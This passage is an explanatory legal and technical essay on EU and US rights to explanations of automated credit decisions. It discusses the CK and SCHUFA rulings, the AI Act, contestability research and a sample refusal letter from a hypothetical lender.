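Sending CK the algorithm would not be enough, because the court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It also held that a company cannot avoid the duty to explain just because its system is complicated. A lender that chooses a large neural network must therefore explain its decisions as clearly as a lender whose model uses two features.

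The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different data, but left the Vienna judges to decide whether it was enough in this case. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual explanation, which *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes as the standard approach in machine learning research for helping people understand decisions about them.

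The ruling's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" may be the hardest to meet. A lender that makes decisions with one model but bases its letters on a simpler approximation could describe a procedure it never used. The court did not discuss methods such as LIME or SHAP, so it remains unclear how closely an approximate explanation has to match the model.

The right to an explanation is also separate from the right to see one's own data and check their accuracy, and CK has both. If the Vienna court finds that the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to her, the company has to explain the difference.

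### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would disclose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see.

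For the toy lender, this means a judge could read the formula and check the applicant's letter against it, even if the applicant never sees the formula. This compromise is sensible, but it helps only people who are willing to start a case. CK won in 2019 and was still waiting for her explanation more than five years later. The ruling did not end her dispute either. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the national court has to decide the case.

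### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A scoring company could argue that it only supplies a number and that its customer makes the decision.

The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Górski's summary, a score from an outside company counts as an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court had paused CK's case to wait for this judgment.

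Without this rule, the scoring company could blame the lender for the decision, and the lender could reply that it didn't know how the score was calculated. But someone still has to show how strongly the lender relied on the score. If loan officers overrule 2 refusals in every 100, the score probably determines the outcome in practice, but this is less clear if they overrule 40. An operations manager who keeps a record of overrides could provide this evidence.

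### Three European rights

Since 20 November 2026, people refused credit in the EU have also been able to rely on the new Consumer Credit Directive. The AI Act contains a third right.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | A credit check involves automated processing of personal data | A decision is based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III (with some exceptions), has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
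| What the person can learn | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | How the lender assessed them, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the decision, and the main elements of the decision |
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the processing, which may be the scoring company | The lender | The deployer |
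| Start | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | Open to argument, but probably December 2027 in practice |

The directive is the easiest for a loan applicant to use because automation only has to be "involved" in the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an officer look at every refusal. As a directive, it takes effect through each country's own laws, and it is too new for anyone to know how courts will interpret it.

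Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the directive already provides that right. Article 86 could matter more to job applicants. If a recruiter reads a model's ranking and then chooses whom to interview, the employer can argue that a person made the decision, so the GDPR right does not apply. Article 86 requires only that the decision was based on the system's output.

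It is unclear when Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the EU postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those listed in Annex III do not apply until 2 December 2027. If a job applicant relies on Article 86 before then, the employer will probably argue that it doesn't apply yet.

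### What an American lender has to say

US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*). This duty dates from the 1970s and applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. The lender must name the main reasons it actually relied on, and cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. But it does not have to explain how or why each reason counted against the applicant.

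The toy lender could therefore send an American applicant two short reasons, "insufficient income" and "missed payments". Both would be true, but she would not learn that the lender would have accepted either one alone. In Europe she would be entitled to more detail, though she may have to ask for it.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published circulars warning lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse giving vague reasons. Darapaneni and colleagues report that it withdrew them in May 2025. The law did not change, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on how to do so when they use AI.

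Some states are adding their own rules. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules for businesses that let automated systems make significant decisions about people with little or no human involvement. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People will be able to ask about the logic of the system and how the business used its output, and can often opt out. But California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules may do more for tenants and job applicants than for bank customers. Colorado's AI law is also due to apply from January 2027.

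### A letter to the refused applicant

The toy lender's applicant has a low income and missed payments, and she scored 0.8 when the limit was 0.5. With some invented details, a European lender could write to her like this:

> We have refused your application for a loan. A computer program calculated your risk score, and nobody on our staff changed the result. You scored 0.8, and we refuse anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The program used two facts about you. Our records show that your income is €19,000 a year, which we count as low because it is below €22,000, and that you missed two credit card payments, in March and April 2025. Neither fact alone would have led to a refusal, because you would have scored 0.3 without the missed payments and 0.4 with an income of at least €22,000. We use these facts because past customers with both a low income and missed payments often failed to repay. The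 program had no information about why you missed the payments. If either fact is wrong, you can tell us, and we will check it and calculate your score again. You can also send us information that the program did not use, such as a new job contract. Maria Huber in our loans team can change the decision, and her number is below. If you disagree with her answer, you can complain to the data protection authority.

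The table compares this letter with what the Court of Justice required.

| The court's standard | The letter |
|---|---|
| The person can understand which data the company used | It names both facts and gives the recorded values |
| The company describes what it actually did | It describes the score, the limit and the lack of human changes, but she has to trust that this is true |
| The explanation is concise and intelligible | It is about 200 words long and contains no formula |
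| The person can contest the decision | She can spot a clerical error, add information and reach someone with the power to change the result |
| Different data would have changed the result (suggested, not required) | It gives one example for each fact |

The letter should meet the standard, but it reveals most of the model, because she now knows three of the four possible scores. A lender that wanted to protect its formula could leave out the numbers and write only that she would have got the loan with a higher income or without the missed payments. That would probably still meet the standard, because the court's suggestion was about whether the result would have been different.

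A lender whose model uses 300 features could not name them all in a letter this short, and would have to make sure the ones it named came from the real model.

### An explanation is weak evidence of a mistake

A good letter explaining a loan refusal may show the applicant how to get a loan next time without helping her prove that the lender should have approved this one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse, in which the person accepts the decision and wants to know what to change, from contestation, in which the person thinks the decision was wrong and wants evidence to overturn it.

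They argue that common explanation methods provide very little of this evidence. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a bigger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That seems backwards, so she might reasonably conclude that the model is wrong. But even if she is right, she has shown only that it is wrong about somebody similar to her. Most models make some mistakes, so the lender could accept her criticism and still be right to refuse her.

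Counterfactuals have the same weakness. An applicant who learns that someone almost identical would have got the loan might feel that this is unfair, even if the small difference matters for a good reason. For example, a lender can approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify overturning a decision by the lender's own standards.

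The most straightforward reason to contest an automated decision is wrong data, such as a clerical error about missed payments on a loan applicant's record. If she proves the error and the model approves her on the corrected data, the lender could refuse her only by doubting the model it relies on for everyone else. To find such errors, people would need to see the data held about them and test the model with a few corrected values.

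The second kind is information that the model did not consider. The applicant might have missed the payments while in hospital and since returned to a steady job. The model cannot take this into account, so she has to persuade a person that these facts change her risk. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that this usually leads to a negotiation, which favours people who are good at negotiating.

The third is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 100 of them from different random starting points, and 70 refuse this applicant while 30 approve her. Then

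chance of error ≥ min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3

If approval is the right decision given her data, the 70 models that would refuse her are wrong, and if refusal is right, the 30 that would approve her are wrong. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Her result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for someone to look at her case again. The 30% is not the chance that her refusal was wrong, because the calculation also covers models that would have approved her.

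According to the paper, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. The case is strongest for evidence of wrong data, since the law clearly lets people see and correct their data. It is weakest for evidence of disagreement between models, because most lenders would have to train many extra models to produce it. The paper answers that the right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and that a company that cannot supply it should perhaps not automate the decision.

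### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Górski argues that many technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with the law but customers learn nothing useful. If a chart shows that being 55 contributed 40% to a refusal, the bank has explained the result in a sense, but the customer still doesn't know whether the bank was allowed to use age or what they can do about the refusal.

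Górski wants companies to justify their decisions instead, with the facts of the case, the relevant rules and contract terms, and an argument that connects them. He compares this to a court judgment, which people expect to give reasons they can check and challenge, not a description of the judge's brain activity or wandering thoughts during the hearing. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency should meet a similar standard.

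Some evidence suggests that legal experts find technical explanations unhelpful. In earlier research by Górski and colleagues, lawyers who saw explanations from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM were unsure what to make of them. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal scholars to assess explanation methods and found problems with how understandable and useful they were. It could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

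However, a justification can hide the real reasons. Górski himself borrows from legal realists, who point out that a judge's real reasons may differ from those in the written judgment. A higher court can at least test the written reasons against the law, but a bank usually has no duty to lend, so it can nearly always find an acceptable reason to refuse. If its model had relied on the applicant's postcode, a well-argued letter about her income would make the refusal harder to challenge.

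The Court of Justice's standard covers part of what Górski wants, because it rules out sending customers a bare formula. It also protects against false justifications by requiring companies to describe what they actually did. The sample letter is meant to do both, with one paragraph on how the program reached the score and another on why the lender uses those facts.

Górski is working on a system in which a language model writes such justifications and a layer of logical rules keeps it accurate.

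The requirements for a good explanation also depend on which law applies. In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) looked beyond the GDPR to product safety, liability and the checks that company directors must make before relying on advice. They concluded that each requires explanations with different properties. A bank therefore cannot assume a letter that adequately explains a decision to a customer will also protect its managers if a faulty model loses money.

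### Can a method score well on legal compliance?

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation method companies need under the AI Act. They concluded that an explanation under Article 86 has to name the features that mattered and no others, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. In their reading, resistance to manipulation is only partly required, and the explanation need not cover the model's whole reasoning.

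They then rated each method out of 5 on these properties and averaged the results in three groups: faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. SHAP came first with

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8

Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, scored 0.68. The same formula gives about 0.67 for the counterfactual method in the same assessment, although the Court of Justice had suggested an explanation very like a counterfactual for CK.

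Averaging the ratings can hide a serious weakness. Companies can manipulate SHAP explanations to hide discrimination, but even if SHAP got the lowest possible rating for resisting manipulation, its score would fall only to 0.73 and it would still come first. A court would be unlikely to accept a misleading explanation just because it was short and stable. The researchers warn that the scores do not prove legal compliance. The scores are best used to narrow down the options before lawyers and engineers look at a particular case.

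### When a supplier has the evidence

A company that owes an explanation may not have the information to write one. Suppose the toy lender buys its model from a software vendor and gets payment histories from a credit agency. When the applicant asks why she was refused, the information needed to answer her is split among the three companies.

| What she needs to know | Who can find out |
|---|---|
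| Why her record shows missed payments | The credit agency |
| How the model combines her income and payments | The vendor |
| What the limit was, and whether an officer reviewed the result | The lender |
| Whether a correction would change the decision | The lender, if the vendor lets it run the model again |

Górski points out that companies in such a chain may not know how the system works outside their own part, because of technical problems, poor communication or trade secrets. The Consumer Credit Directive makes the lender responsible to the customer but does not give the lender the vendor's formula. The SCHUFA ruling can make an outside scoring company answerable too, but the customer then has to deal with two companies.

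*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests a partial solution, in which each explanation comes with a card that states what the explanation shows and its limits. The vendor could provide the cards with the instructions that Article 13 of the AI Act will require, and the deployer could use them to write explanations for the people affected. A useful card for a SHAP chart would name the reference customer.

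A card describes the method, but the lender also needs the facts of each case. An operations manager should secure access to them in the contract, before customers complain. The vendor should keep the version of the model that made each decision and let the lender rerun it with corrected data. If a vendor refuses because its model is a trade secret, the lender should look for another vendor, because it will still owe its customers an explanation. The credit agency should agree to answer questions about disputed records within a few days.
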